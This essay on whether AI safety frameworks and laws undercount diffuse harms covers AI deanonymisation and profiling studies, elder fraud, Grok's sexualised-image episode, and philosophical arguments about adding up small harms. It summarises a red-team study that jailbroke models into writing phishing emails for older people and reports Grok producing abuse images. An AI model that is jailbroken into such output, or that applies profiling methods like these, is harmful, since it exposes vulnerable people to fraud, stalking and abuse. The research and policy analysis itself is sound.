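These success rates are probably higher than they would be for the general public, because people who link their accounts to their real names are not trying hard to hide. The rate also varies widely. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) matched 43 of 1,250 interviews about AI (3.4 per cent) to named people, though they could not be certain of the matches. Anthropic had removed identifying details from the interviews before publishing them. Wen and Li then wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit and had their own web pages. The best of 15 model configurations identified about 48 per cent of those people.

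Newer models are also better at this. On 143 of the artificial interviews, each of which at least one model had already solved, GPT-4.1 Mini with web search named 42 per cent of the people. GPT-5.6 Terra, released about fifteen months later, named 95 per cent at its highest setting. GPT-4.1 Mini is a small model, so the comparison somewhat exaggerates the pace of improvement.

### Working out what people did not say

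Inferring personal details about someone can be dangerous even when their name is no secret. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeats an example from earlier research in which someone complains about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work. A model can infer from this unusual traffic manoeuvre that the writer lives in Melbourne. Staab and colleagues had already shown that language models could guess traits such as income and location from short texts with up to 85 per cent accuracy, at about a hundredth of the cost of human investigators.

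Chen and colleagues went further and built an agent that starts with little more than a name and an employer or university, then collects scattered information about the person from the web and combines it into a profile. The profiles, which a headhunter or a stalker might want, were more than 90 per cent accurate, and each took less than ten minutes to produce and cost under $3.

A model can also give away facts about its own user. An assistant that knows its user is ill may decline an invitation for them in words that let the recipient guess the illness. *InferPriv* (2026) tests for such leaks by comparing each case with a control in which the assistant has no sensitive facts to reveal. The comparison separates the leak from what the recipient could have guessed anyway.

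### Following everyone at once

Many phone apps pass users' locations to data brokers, which sell the records without names. In *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, Thees, Müller and Templ (2026) tested whether an AI agent could restore the names. They recruited 43 volunteers in Switzerland and simulated three weeks of phone locations around each person's real home and workplace. The agent worked out where each phone was at night and during the working day, looked up the addresses, and searched public registers, company websites and social media. It named 19 people, 18 of them correctly. When the researchers checked for themselves, they found that only 25 of the 43 could be identified from public sources.

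Each attempt took 17 minutes and cost $2.24. Thees and colleagues mention one broker's dataset with more than 50 billion locations from 12 million American phones. At the same price, an attempt on every phone would cost about $27 million and, with 10,000 attempts running at once, take two weeks. This estimate is rough, since websites may block searches on such a scale and results from 43 Swiss volunteers are weak evidence of how many Americans the agent could name. The researchers also did not time a human analyst on the same task. But $27 million is a small sum for a government, and once the agent has named a phone's owner, the phone's whole record shows where that person went.

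Public evidence that governments buy such data is stronger than evidence that they analyse it with language models. Gizmodo describes a 404 Media report that the US Department of Homeland Security buys location data collected through phone advertising. *AI-Powered Surveillance Is Turning the United States into a Digital Police State* (Epstein 2026), an article for the campaign group ACLU of Massachusetts, says that Palantir and Babel Street combine Americans' personal data in huge government databases, and that police and federal agents can use location data to track people at protests. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies* is more tentative about intelligence services, saying that they "appear" to use AI to make sense of vast amounts of data and can "likely" map relationships and predict movements. The agencies work in secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to be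 more definite.

AI companies can forbid such uses. In February 2026 Anthropic said that it supported lawful foreign intelligence work but opposed using its models for mass surveillance of Americans. It noted that agencies may already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant. OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon did not explicitly rule out using such data, according to Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026). Unlike Anthropic's restriction, which depends on the customer and the purpose, a capability threshold depends only on what the model can do. This makes thresholds an awkward way to limit government surveillance, since governments are often paying customers acting within the law.

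Bengio and colleagues found that company frameworks give unlawful surveillance less emphasis. Their list of the risks that twelve of the frameworks cover includes neither surveillance nor privacy for any company. Their own report covered privacy in 2025, but they later dropped it to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. That was a reasonable way to narrow a long survey, but deanonymisation now looks like such a risk because newer models are much better at it.

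Even broader proposals can omit loss of privacy without a breach. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) counts severe harm to human rights and unwelcome changes to social norms as intolerable. Its eight categories of risk include discrimination and socioeconomic disruption but not surveillance or privacy.

### A measurable ability with an unmeasured harm

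Deanonymisation may be the easiest diffuse harm to test for before a model's release. A company can take profiles whose owners it knows, remove the names, and report how many people the model identifies, how often it is wrong and what each attempt costs. Wen and Li want developers to include this in their safety tests. The results would also show what the model adds to earlier methods, since those available in 2021 identified almost nobody in the Hacker News experiment.

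As with stolen medical records, the harm is much harder to express in deaths or dollars. A few people, such as dissidents, might die because someone identified them, but most victims would suffer embarrassment, harassment or the loss of a job. Some victims would never be counted, such as a person who stops asking an online forum about an embarrassing illness for fear of being identified, and who is harmed even if nobody tries to identify them.

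For the same reason, the loss has no clear date. It could have happened when the nurse wrote her posts, when a capable model became available, or when her manager ran the search. Someone applying a single-incident clause would find only a long series of searches, most of them legal and each affecting one person.

Only some forms of the harm are reversible. A legislature can stop the monitoring by forbidding agencies to buy location data and ordering them to delete what they have. But it cannot make the nurse's manager forget her name. Deleting old posts may not help either, because Chen and colleagues found cases in which AI search tools still displayed people's details, including phone numbers, after the original posts were gone. People also wrote those posts years ago, when they had good reason to think an invented name would protect them.

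A company that set a threshold for this ability would still need safeguards that work. Lermen and colleagues are pessimistic about such safeguards because their method consists of summarising, searching and ranking, each of which looks like ordinary work. In Wen and Li's tests, an instruction to protect privacy cut the average success rate from 75.1 to 21.6 per cent, but in 37 per cent of the answers that withheld a name, the model had already come across the name while searching. Two of the five best configurations used models that anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. One company's safeguards might therefore protect few people, though they could still hinder attackers who rely on the most convenient services.

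### Whether a watched society is destabilised

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) offers a way to argue that constant monitoring could amount to the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" that Anthropic's policy treats as catastrophic. The paper distinguishes decisive risks, in which an abrupt event wipes out humanity or permanently cripples it, from accumulative risks, in which smaller disruptions weaken institutions until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

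Surveillance is one of five groups of harms in Kasirzadeh's imagined world of 2040. People censor themselves because they believe they are being watched, and public debate suffers. When citizens resist, governments watch them more closely, which further weakens democratic institutions. The other four groups of harms, which are manipulation, insecurity, economic upheaval and violations of rights, add to the damage. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents, and societies that no longer trust their institutions cannot restore order.

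One could fairly object that this stretches the term. Kasirzadeh considers a similar objection, that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or preventing recovery. She answers that the modern world is so interconnected that a local failure can spread everywhere, as COVID-19 did. This makes a global collapse more plausible, but it doesn't show that surveillance would cause one. The trigger in the scenario is an attack on power grids, which thresholds for hacking are already meant to prevent.

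"Destabilised" also seems the wrong word for a closely watched society. A government that can identify every critic may be extremely stable, because its opponents cannot organise without exposing themselves. The harm is that people lose the means to change their government. Kasirzadeh's definition of existential risk could cover this harm, because it includes an "unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive". Anthropic's wording fits the harm less well, although the company's worry about upsetting the global balance of power is related. On the plain meaning that Anthropic asks for, monitoring in one country would probably not be catastrophic, but monitoring that made governments hard to remove across much of the world might be.

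Even a company that accepted the accumulative view could hardly calculate how much its own model contributed to a country's loss of trust. Kasirzadeh recommends that separate bodies monitor different parts of society and share what they find, much as financial regulators watch for risks that no single bank can see.

### The companies' own records

AI companies also hold a lot of private information. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) notes that people's conversations with chatbots routinely contain sensitive details, which together may reveal more than users expect. *Localizing Text Anonymization for Trustworthy AI* (2026) points out that prompts, uploaded documents and stored conversations create a privacy risk even if the company never trains a model on them. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, so one popular company's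 records could describe a large share of a country's adults.

Removing names from these records would not make them safe. Ko and colleagues gave agents redacted records of people's exchanges with AI systems, and the agents traced some of the records to specific individuals by checking clues against public sources. Anthropic had also removed identifying details from the interviews in which Wen and Li found their 43 matches.

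Capability thresholds do not address this risk, because it comes from the data a company stores. Even a company with a mediocre chatbot could hold very revealing conversations. The security that frameworks require is mainly meant to prevent theft of the model. Some safeguards give companies a reason to keep more data. OpenAI's monitoring of high-risk users across several conversations, for example, requires some record of what they wrote. A company's privacy policy and data-protection law govern how long it keeps such records and who may read them.

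## Harm aimed at vulnerable groups

OpenAI and the legislatures of California and New York measure severe harm by total deaths, injuries and financial losses. These totals don't show who the victims are or how badly each one suffers. Both matter when criminals choose their victims, as scammers do when they look for older people who have savings and no one to ask for advice.

### Equal losses that hurt unequally

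Suppose a swindler takes $2,000 from a pensioner with $5,000 in savings and $2,000 from someone with $500,000. Both thefts add the same amount to total losses, but the pensioner loses 40 per cent of her savings while the other victim loses 0.4 per cent. Economists often assume that welfare rises with the logarithm of wealth, which means that equal percentage losses reduce welfare equally. On that assumption, the pensioner's loss is about 127 times as bad (ln(5,000/3,000) ÷ ln(500,000/498,000)), and the richer victim would have to lose $200,000 to suffer as much.

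Dollar totals also give less weight to people who own less, because less can be stolen from them. Emptying the accounts of 1,000 people with $5,000 each adds $5 million to the total, the same as taking 1 per cent from 1,000 people with $500,000 each. Counting victims would not distinguish the two cases either.

A total can also hide how heavily a harm falls on one group. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites that host forged pornography or intrusive pictures for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members, or 7 per cent, to forged pornography. Of these, 46 were women, which is about one in six of the female members, compared with one in a hundred of the men. However, only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Many of the other links were advertisements for image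 tools beside a politician's portrait, or search results for pages that may never have held such images.

None of the four large developers' definitions of severe harm gives extra weight to victims who have less or would find it harder to recover. Raman and colleagues come closer by listing inequality among the harms that could make a risk intolerable. Weighting a loss by its share of the victim's savings would be difficult in practice, because crime statistics usually record only victims' ages and losses. Age is a poor substitute for savings because many older people are well off.

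### Fraud against older people

The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3, 2026) received 201,266 complaints from people aged 60 or over in 2025, 37 per cent more than the year before. Their reported losses rose 59 per cent to $7.7 billion, an average of $38,500 each. AARP, an American organisation for older people, says that people in their thirties and forties reported losing $4.6 billion, and that many victims never report fraud.

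Older people tend to have more savings, so a dollar total makes them more visible, which is unusual for a vulnerable group. But within the group, it gives the most weight to the wealthiest. The 12,444 people who lost more than $100,000 made up 6 per cent of the older complainants and accounted for at least 16 per cent of the losses.

Even these losses are small beside OpenAI's figure for severe harm. At the 2025 rate, older Americans would take about 26 years to lose $200 billion, and only some of that would involve AI. Only 3,143 of their complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $352 million. These made up 14 per cent of all AI-related complaints to IC3 but 39 per cent of the losses. The true totals are probably higher, because IC3 notes that many victims don't realise a scammer used AI, but some of those frauds would have succeeded without it. IC3 has no earlier figures for older people's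 AI-related complaints, so its data cannot show how much AI contributed to the rise in losses.

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) worked with Reuters journalists to test phishing emails. They first made 240 requests to six leading models for messages that would deceive older people. Some requests were blunt, and others used tricks to get around the models' safeguards. Claude and GPT-5 were the least likely to comply. The models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and Meta each complied with at least one kind of request 70 per cent of the time or more.

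The researchers then sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 volunteers from a seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. Twelve of the volunteers (11 per cent) clicked on a link. Meta's models drew the most clicks, with 8 from 91 emails, compared with 3 from 83 for Grok and none from 73 for DeepSeek's and OpenAI's models.

The experiment measured clicks rather than financial losses, and the volunteers knew they were taking part in a study of emails, which may have made them more careful. A more serious limitation is that the researchers sent no human-written emails for comparison. A competent swindler might have fooled just as many volunteers without AI, so the experiment shows that the AI-written emails can work but does not show whether they add to the harm.

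None of the four large developers currently has a threshold specifically for fraud. Meta's framework included widespread fraud and scams at the time of the experiment, but a dozen clicks could not show that a model had reached that level. Ordinary defences did stop some scams and misuse. One volunteer who clicked, a retired doctor aged 85, had recently almost lost money to a real scam, but his bank declined the payment. OpenAI had also reported disrupting more than forty malicious networks that used its models.

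Regulators have been much slower. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) concerns scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures. The Commission reached this finding on 3 December 2026, more than two and a half years after it opened the case, and Meta can still contest it. The Digital Services Act is the EU's law on online platforms, so Meta's duties under it do not depend on whose model made the advertisement or whether AI was involved.

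### Grok's sexualised images

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, is built into his social network, X. It offered image generation and editing to all users in December 2025, as Rankin reported in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (2026). Users soon asked it to undress people, including children, in photographs.

At one point Grok users could make and share more than 6,000 sexualised images an hour, according to Bryant in *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. A study of 50,000 posts mentioning Grok, reported by Computer Weekly, found that more than half of the images showed people in minimal clothing, and that 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. Bengio and colleagues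 describe such harms as well documented, but say that systematic data on how common and how severe they are remains limited.

A capability threshold apparently played no part in the response. METR compared twelve frameworks, including xAI's, but named Cohere's, not xAI's, as covering child sexual exploitation. The regulators and states that acted against Musk's companies relied on laws about online safety, privacy and consumer protection. California's definition of catastrophic risk would not have required xAI to plan for the episode either, because people requested the images and no one was making a weapon.

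The episode fits OpenAI's five criteria well if forged sexual images count as a grave injury. The harm has already happened, and a developer can test whether a model refuses such requests. In 2021 a skilled person could forge a nude photograph, but could not produce 6,000 an hour at almost no cost. Victims feel the harm at once, and nobody can recall every copy. The victims very likely numbered in the thousands. If such images do not count as a grave injury, the episode hardly qualifies, because the victims lost little money.

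The main responses came over eleven months in 2026:

| Date | Response |
|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, contacts X |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| By 15 January | X says it has stopped Grok from making intimate images of people |
| 26 January | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| 6 February | The UK makes it illegal to create such images without consent, or to request them |
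| 11 June | Canada's Privacy Commissioner finds that X and xAI broke privacy law |
| 23 November | Virginia and Oregon sue under consumer-protection laws |
| 2 December | The EU bans AI tools designed to make such images |

X changed the product within ten days of Ofcom's first contact, which is fast compared with most regulation. But at the peak rate, users could have made 1.4 million images in that time. X's restriction on editing pictures of real people in revealing clothes applied only where such images are illegal, according to Crowell's *UK regulators move to curb AI nudification tools*. The restriction was also unreliable. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters investigation in which Grok still made sexualised images of people even after users said the people had not consented.

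The Privacy Commissioner of Canada (2026) found that xAI had launched the image tool without proper safeguards or enough thought about harm to privacy. A framework could prevent this kind of failure. The Commissioner could only recommend changes afterwards, and xAI accepted some, according to BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes*. The finding may still influence other developers. Samra, a lawyer, takes it as a sign that companies may be accountable for misuse they could have foreseen.

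Laws on online platforms also had gaps. Ofcom (2026) said in February that it could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone version of Grok, because the UK's Online Safety Act covers chatbots only in certain cases, such as when users can share the results with one another. The EU required X to assess the risks of its own service every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as "low risk". An AI company's safety framework could likewise leave out a product or define a danger too narrowly.

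Ofcom had moved to deciding the case by October, but neither it nor the European Commission had reached a final decision by early December.

### Children and chatbots

Dollar losses are an especially poor measure of the harm crime does to children. IC3 received 5,151 extortion complaints from people under 18 in 2025, with losses of $468,831, or $91 per complaint. People aged 60 or over filed 9,111 extortion complaints and lost $54.3 million, or about $5,960 per complaint, 65 times the average for minors. Yet IC3 links the rise in online crime against children partly to sexual extortion, and describes a violent group that coerces children into harming themselves, sometimes fatally. Few of the extortion complaints from minors seem to involve AI, which came up in only 355 of their 13,168 complaints of all kinds.

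The lawsuits from Virginia and Oregon deal more directly with harm to children from a chatbot. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that Musk's companies removed standard safeguards to win users for Grok and advertised a "spicy mode" designed to produce nudity. SpaceXSI, the AI subsidiary of SpaceX and one of the defendants, calls sexual content involving minors abhorrent and blames "bad actors" who found ways to misuse the tool. The company says it promptly tightened its protections.

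The states sued about eleven months after Grok's image tools reached all users. A lawsuit can win compensation or force a company to change its product, and the prospect of being sued may deter other companies. Consumer-protection law also lets a state argue that a product was unsafe without showing a minimum amount of harm.

Chatbots can also harm children through conversation alone, and Rankin mentions growing concern about unhealthy relationships between young people and chatbots. None of the current thresholds fits this harm well. Google's level for harmful manipulation comes closest because it covers influence over many exchanges, but it requires the expected harm to reach a severe scale. OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion. If chatbots contributed to the deaths of forty children in a year, most people would call it a disaster, but it would be far below OpenAI's "thousands" and below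 California's 50.

### Whether a frontier threshold is the wrong tool

There is a good case for handling these harms outside capability thresholds, however grave they are, because models need only modest abilities to cause them. An old model can write a convincing letter posing as someone's grandchild, and nearly any modern image model could forge a nude photograph if its safeguards allowed it. A threshold that almost every model crosses does not help a company decide which models need stronger safeguards. The company could simply bar all its image tools from making fake nude images of real people.

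The harm also depends heavily on how a company designs and runs its product. According to internal documents that Vergnolle cites, Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. Testing the model's ability would not have revealed how few people worked on safety. Whether a chatbot checks its users' ages and how it responds to a distressed user may matter more for children than how well it reasons.

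This argument is a stronger objection to making these harms depend on a level of capability than to including them in a framework at all. All six models in Heiding and Lermen's experiment could presumably write a phishing email, but they differed widely in how often they agreed to do so. Safeguards therefore make a difference even when the ability is common. A framework could require them before any release, whatever the model's test scores, so a company would not have to wait for a regulator's letter.

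But such a promise would bind only the company that made it. Shultz and colleagues found that most forged sexual images of politicians are on small websites, often based abroad, and some of the tools for making them use models anyone can download. They recommend giving legal duties to app stores, payment companies, web hosts and domain registrars, which could cut off a website whichever model it used.

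## The argument that thresholds undercount diffuse harm

The case for including fraud, mass data theft and privacy erosion in capability thresholds combines claims about counting, ethics, technology and law. One can accept most of them and still reject the conclusion, so it helps to write the argument out:

1. Some diffuse harms fall outside the definitions of severe harm because of how companies and legislatures count harm, not because the total is small.
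2. A large total of small harms matters morally.
3. The most capable AI models add materially to these harms.
4. No other rule deals with these harms as firmly as a capability threshold would.
5. Therefore, companies' thresholds should include them.

### Equal totals with different results

A definition undercounts diffuse harm if it includes a concentrated harm but leaves out a dispersed one of the same size. A high limit alone does not have this effect. OpenAI's figure of hundreds of billions of dollars, for example, excludes both a power cut that costs $50 billion and frauds that total $50 billion. The table applies this test to theft by unsupervised AI agents. In each row, the sum stolen just reaches the definition's limit, if it has one.

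| Definition | Stolen in one attack | Stolen in many separate frauds |
|---|---|---|
| California and New York | Counts | Does not count |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Counts as severe | Counts as severe, but may be neither instantaneous nor irremediable |
| Google | Counts | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Counts if it destabilises a global system | Same test, but harder to meet |
| EU AI Act | Can count | Can count |

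The undercount is clearest in the two state laws. Under their single-incident clause, a $1.05 billion theft from one bank would count, but the same amount stolen by unconnected fraudsters would not.

OpenAI's definition allows harm from separate incidents to add up. Slow fraud may still fail OpenAI's other criteria because banks and police have time to respond, but that time is likely to reduce the final loss, so excluding slow fraud for this reason is at least partly a judgement about the harm itself. Anthropic applies the same test to both thefts. The sudden theft is more likely to start a run on the banks, which is a real difference in effects. The undercount is therefore systematic in the state laws but only partial or doubtful in the companies' own definitions.

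A company can also undercount a harm by never writing a threat model for it, even if its definition would allow one. In a 2025 paper from the University of California, Berkeley, Raman and colleagues make a criticism of this kind. They say that company frameworks concentrate on catastrophic events and advanced, sometimes futuristic capabilities. They argue that this leaves out existing hazards and slow effects, such as large-scale discrimination or the decay of democratic norms, and lets companies escape accountability for them.

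Their first draft, from November 2024, covered only capabilities that malicious people could use. They widened it after policy debates and their workshops pointed to the cumulative effect of AI systems in critical fields as the most likely source of insidious harm. They now want thresholds to address small harms that compound, as well as single catastrophes. They add that people might tolerate a different level of risk if they measured it by quality of life instead of deaths.

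Since Raman and colleagues wrote, Google has added a threshold for manipulation to its framework, while OpenAI has stopped tracking persuasion under its own. Raman and colleagues set out to widen the list of risks but left out surveillance and privacy, which suggests these harms are easy to overlook.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, offer an explanation they call trajectory neglect. Catastrophes are easier to picture, trace to a cause and test for than harms that build up through daily use. They argue mainly from research on social media and do not measure how much AI companies neglect such harms. They also point out that accumulated harm can exceed the total harm of the individual incidents. For example, details that someone shares with a chatbot for separate tasks may reveal much more when combined. A definition that only added up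 incidents would miss that additional harm.

### Whether small harms add up

Suppose hackers copy the records of 150 million people. Every victim spends an hour, worth $25, changing passwords and freezing credit files. One victim in 10,000 (15,000 people in total) also loses $20,000 to fraud. Thirty die or suffer grave injuries, for instance because a violent former partner finds out where they live. The lost hours come to $3.75 billion and the fraud to $300 million, so the breach passes a $1 billion threshold only if the hours count.

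OpenAI's definition already allows for diffuse losses. Much of the economic damage from an attack on a power grid would consist of spoiled food, closed shops and lost wages, spread over millions of people. A company that counts those losses can hardly object in principle to counting the hour a data breach victim spends on the phone to a bank. Philosophers disagree about the moral question of whether to add up such losses.

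In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a thousand torturers, each with one victim. Each torturer turns a switch on the victim's machine a thousand times. No single turn makes a noticeable difference, but together they cause severe pain. Later, each torturer instead presses a button that turns the switch once on all thousand machines. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that each of these "Harmless Torturers" acts just as wrongly as before.

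Parfit considered two explanations of why each torturer acts wrongly. Each may impose a great total of suffering, made up of a thousand tiny parts, or each may belong to a group that together causes severe pain. In 1984 he preferred the second explanation because it does not require believing that a pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing. By the time of *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he had decided that appealing to what a group does together is never necessary. Shrader-Frechette (1987) found Parfit's main arguments highly questionable but agreed that one should not ignore unnoticeable harms to large numbers of people.

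Parfit's torturers are like shops that each add one face-recognition camera to a city, where no single camera noticeably reduces anyone's privacy. Fraud is an easier case. If ten companies' models each add $10 million of fraud, each model contributes to 20,000 losses of $500, which most of the victims will notice. The companies' responsibility therefore doesn't depend on which of Parfit's explanations is right.

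The lost hours in the breach are small but noticeable harms, and Parfit thought it a mistake to ignore harms like these too. A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus might delay a thousand people by two seconds each, or 33 minutes in total, which is perhaps much more than the driver saves. If all commuters dismiss such delays as trivial, they all end up stuck in traffic.

He made a similar point about small chances. If each reactor component has a one-in-a-million chance of failing on a given day and causing a catastrophe, an engineer should not ignore that chance, because with many components in many reactors, a catastrophe will happen fairly soon. In the breach, each person's chance of death or grave injury is one in five million, which hardly anyone would worry about, but the hackers impose that chance on 150 million people.

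In *Comparing Harms*, Norcross (1997) defended the much stronger conclusion that enough mild headaches are worse than a death. He reasoned that for almost any misfortune, a somewhat lesser one is worse if enough people suffer it. Enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle, and enough headaches are worse than one sprained ankle. A chain of such comparisons leads from one death, through mutilations and broken bones, down to headaches. If "worse than" is transitive (if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A is worse than C), some number of headaches must be worse than one death. A similar chain could run from a death, through ruined savings and lost wages, to an hour on the phone.

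Norcross did not say how many headaches would outweigh a death, but OpenAI's figures for severe harm imply an exchange rate between deaths and lost hours. On the lowest readings of those figures, one death or grave injury is as bad as $100 million in economic damage, or four million lost hours at $25 each. The 150 million hours lost to the breach would then be as bad as 37.5 deaths or grave injuries, more than the thirty that the breach causes directly.

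One way to resist Norcross is to insist that death is worse than any number of lesser misfortunes. He replied that, if so, it would be better for everyone in the universe to suffer severe mutilation than for one person to die. Another is to deny that "worse than" is transitive. Norcross imagined a driver who can send a runaway trolley towards one death, a million broken legs or ten billion mild headaches. If "worse than" is not transitive, each choice could be worse than one of the others, and the driver would have no permissible option. A company dividing its safety budget among epidemics, assaults and petty fraud could face the same difficulty.

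Some philosophers dispute these replies. Dorsey (2009) defends the view that no number of headaches outweighs the loss of a good life, and in *Aggregating harms*, Carlson (2008) finds a false assumption in Norcross's main argument.

In *Great harms from small benefits grow* (1998), Norcross argued from more ordinary judgements. One death is better than five million people each running a one-in-a-million risk of death, since about five of them would die. But it also seems better for five million people to run that risk than for all of them to have a headache for a day. It follows that one death is better than five million headaches. A critic could answer that people may choose to run a small risk to avoid a headache, but the victims of a breach made no such choice.

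The case for counting breaches requires only that companies give lost hours some weight when deciding whether a safeguard or a delay is worthwhile, not that those hours outweigh a death.

T. M. Scanlon resisted adding up small harms to many people in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). In his example, Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, where equipment has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To rescue him, the staff must switch off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that has an hour to run. Waiting would not make the injury worse. Scanlon thought that they should rescue Jones at once, however many people are watching. On his theory, one must be able to justify an act to each person separately, so Jones's agony is weighed against each viewer's disappointment individually, never against the total. Bertram (2006), in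 *Philosophers and the World Cup*, doubted that most people share this intuition.

On Scanlon's view, the lost hours don't count when assessing the breach, but the thirty people who die or suffer grave injuries are at least as badly off as Jones. His view may even favour holding a model back. Delaying a release protects a few people from grave harm by interrupting a service for millions of users, who are in much the same position as the viewers. The comparison changes if some of those users would have used the model to save lives.

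Before the breach, though, nobody knows who the thirty will be. Nobody has a strong complaint if a company considers only the risk each person runs in advance, but thirty people do if it considers what actually happens. The philosopher Suikkanen proposes that followers of Scanlon count both the harms that occur and the risks people have to live under. Francis objects that looking only at advance risks gives too much priority to identified victims over statistical ones. This matters for thresholds because a company applies them before anyone can name the people they would protect.

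Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, takes a position between Norcross's and a refusal to ever add claims. Many people would save a large number from permanent bed confinement rather than save one person from death, but would save that one person rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve explains both judgements by adding up only claims that are strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. His test, from *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize* (2017), is whether one could sympathise with a person's wish to put her own claim first. He also gives more weight to people who would be worse off without help, so a poor pensioner's claim is stronger than a rich person's claim over the same sum.

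On Voorhoeve's view, the lost hours would not count if protecting people from the breach meant leaving others exposed to a deadly epidemic, because few people could sympathise with someone who put an hour of her time ahead of a stranger's life. The thirty gravest claims would count, and so might some of the 15,000, such as a pensioner who loses everything. But if the alternative is that users wait a month for a better chatbot, the lost hours count as well, because the competing claims are just as slight. Voorhoeve's view is a guide to choosing between groups of people, but a company has to define severe harm before it knows what the competing claims will be.

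A breach also harms people to different degrees, and Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, argues that views like Voorhoeve's give strange results for such mixed groups. For example, a lifeboat crew can save either 100 people from mild impairment or ten people elsewhere from severe impairment, and heads for the 100. The crew then learns that a dying person is with the 100. If the most serious claim on either side decides which others are strong enough to count, the 100 mild claims no longer count, and the crew must compare one death with ten severe impairments. On Tomlin's assumptions, it should turn round and save the ten. Similarly, a company that learned that one victim of a breach would die might have to give that breach a lower priority.

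Comparing each claim only with the strongest claim on the other side avoids this result, but then identical claims can count in one group and not in the other. Mann's *The relevance view* defends Voorhoeve's position against Tomlin.

On all these views, the thirty people who die or suffer grave injuries count for something, at least once it is clear that somebody will. The views differ mainly over the lost hours. Without those hours, the breach amounts to $300 million and thirty deaths or grave injuries, which is below every numerical limit in the frameworks and laws. This is awkward for supporters of a threshold, because the total is large mainly because of losses that some philosophers would leave out.

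### What radiation experts do with tiny doses

Radiation protection experts have dealt with a similar problem for decades. They add up exposure as a collective dose, the average dose multiplied by the number of people exposed. If an accident gave 150 million people 10 microsieverts each, about as much as they get from natural sources in a day and a half, the collective dose would be 1,500 person-sieverts. At a commonly used risk of about 5 per cent per sievert, it would cause 75 fatal cancers.

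The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), whose recommendations underlie most countries' radiation rules, warned against this calculation in 2007. Researchers have observed extra cancers only at much higher doses, so a forecast of 75 deaths is much less certain than it looks. For planning, the ICRP still assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, even at tiny doses. It uses collective dose to compare protective measures, such as two ways of organising repairs at a nuclear plant, and recommends separate limits for individuals.

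The ICRP's objection concerns evidence, so it does not support the view that small harms never add up. If the accident really killed 75 people, nobody would discount their deaths because the doses were small. In the breach, researchers could survey the victims and estimate the lost hours fairly well. But they could hardly confirm thirty deaths and injuries spread among 150 million people over several years, since each might have had another cause. Parfit mentions a dose of radiation that becomes the unknown cause of a fatal cancer many years later, and an address leaked in a breach can likewise be the unknown cause of later harm.

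A company could follow the ICRP's practice and use totals of small losses to compare safeguards. For example, it could judge which of two filters prevents more fraud without knowing whether fraud costs $1 billion or $10 billion. To apply a limit such as $200 billion, however, it would have to predict the total loss, which is much closer to the calculation the ICRP warns against.

### How much the models add

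The evidence that frontier models add materially to diffuse harm is strong for identifying the people behind anonymous accounts, where an older method found almost nobody. It is weaker for fraud and data theft, because nobody knows how much would have happened without the models. Li and colleagues reasonably argue that such uncertainty should lead to better studies and not automatically to a lower priority for these harms.

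The choice of baseline can also hide an increase in risk. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) criticises frameworks that compare each new model with earlier AI systems, because companies may gradually accept intolerable risks as normal. Measured this way, each release adds only a little risk, much as each of Parfit's torturers adds only a little pain. The criticism fits Meta's 2025 wording better than OpenAI's or Google's, which use fixed baselines.

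A company might answer that its own restraint would achieve nothing, because swindlers would use another model. An example from Parfit supports this up to a point. A thousand people each have a pint of water to pour into a cart, which will carry it to a thousand wounded, thirsty men in a desert. Each person should pour, although each pint gives each man only an extra thousandth of a pint. But someone who arrives when the cart is full has no reason to add another pint, because it would spill.

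That latecomer knows the cart is full, but a company seldom knows that every swindler it turned away would find an equally good substitute. If ten companies all rely on this excuse, each company's substitutes may exist only because the other nine relied on it too.

### Whether other rules are as firm

The companies reply that they kept their frameworks narrow on purpose, because a framework that covered every harm would be worse at preventing catastrophes. OpenAI wants the gravest risks to get attention that matches their size, and Anthropic wants its policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. Both leave lesser harms to other policies and safety measures, and neither has to deny that fraud or loss of privacy matters.

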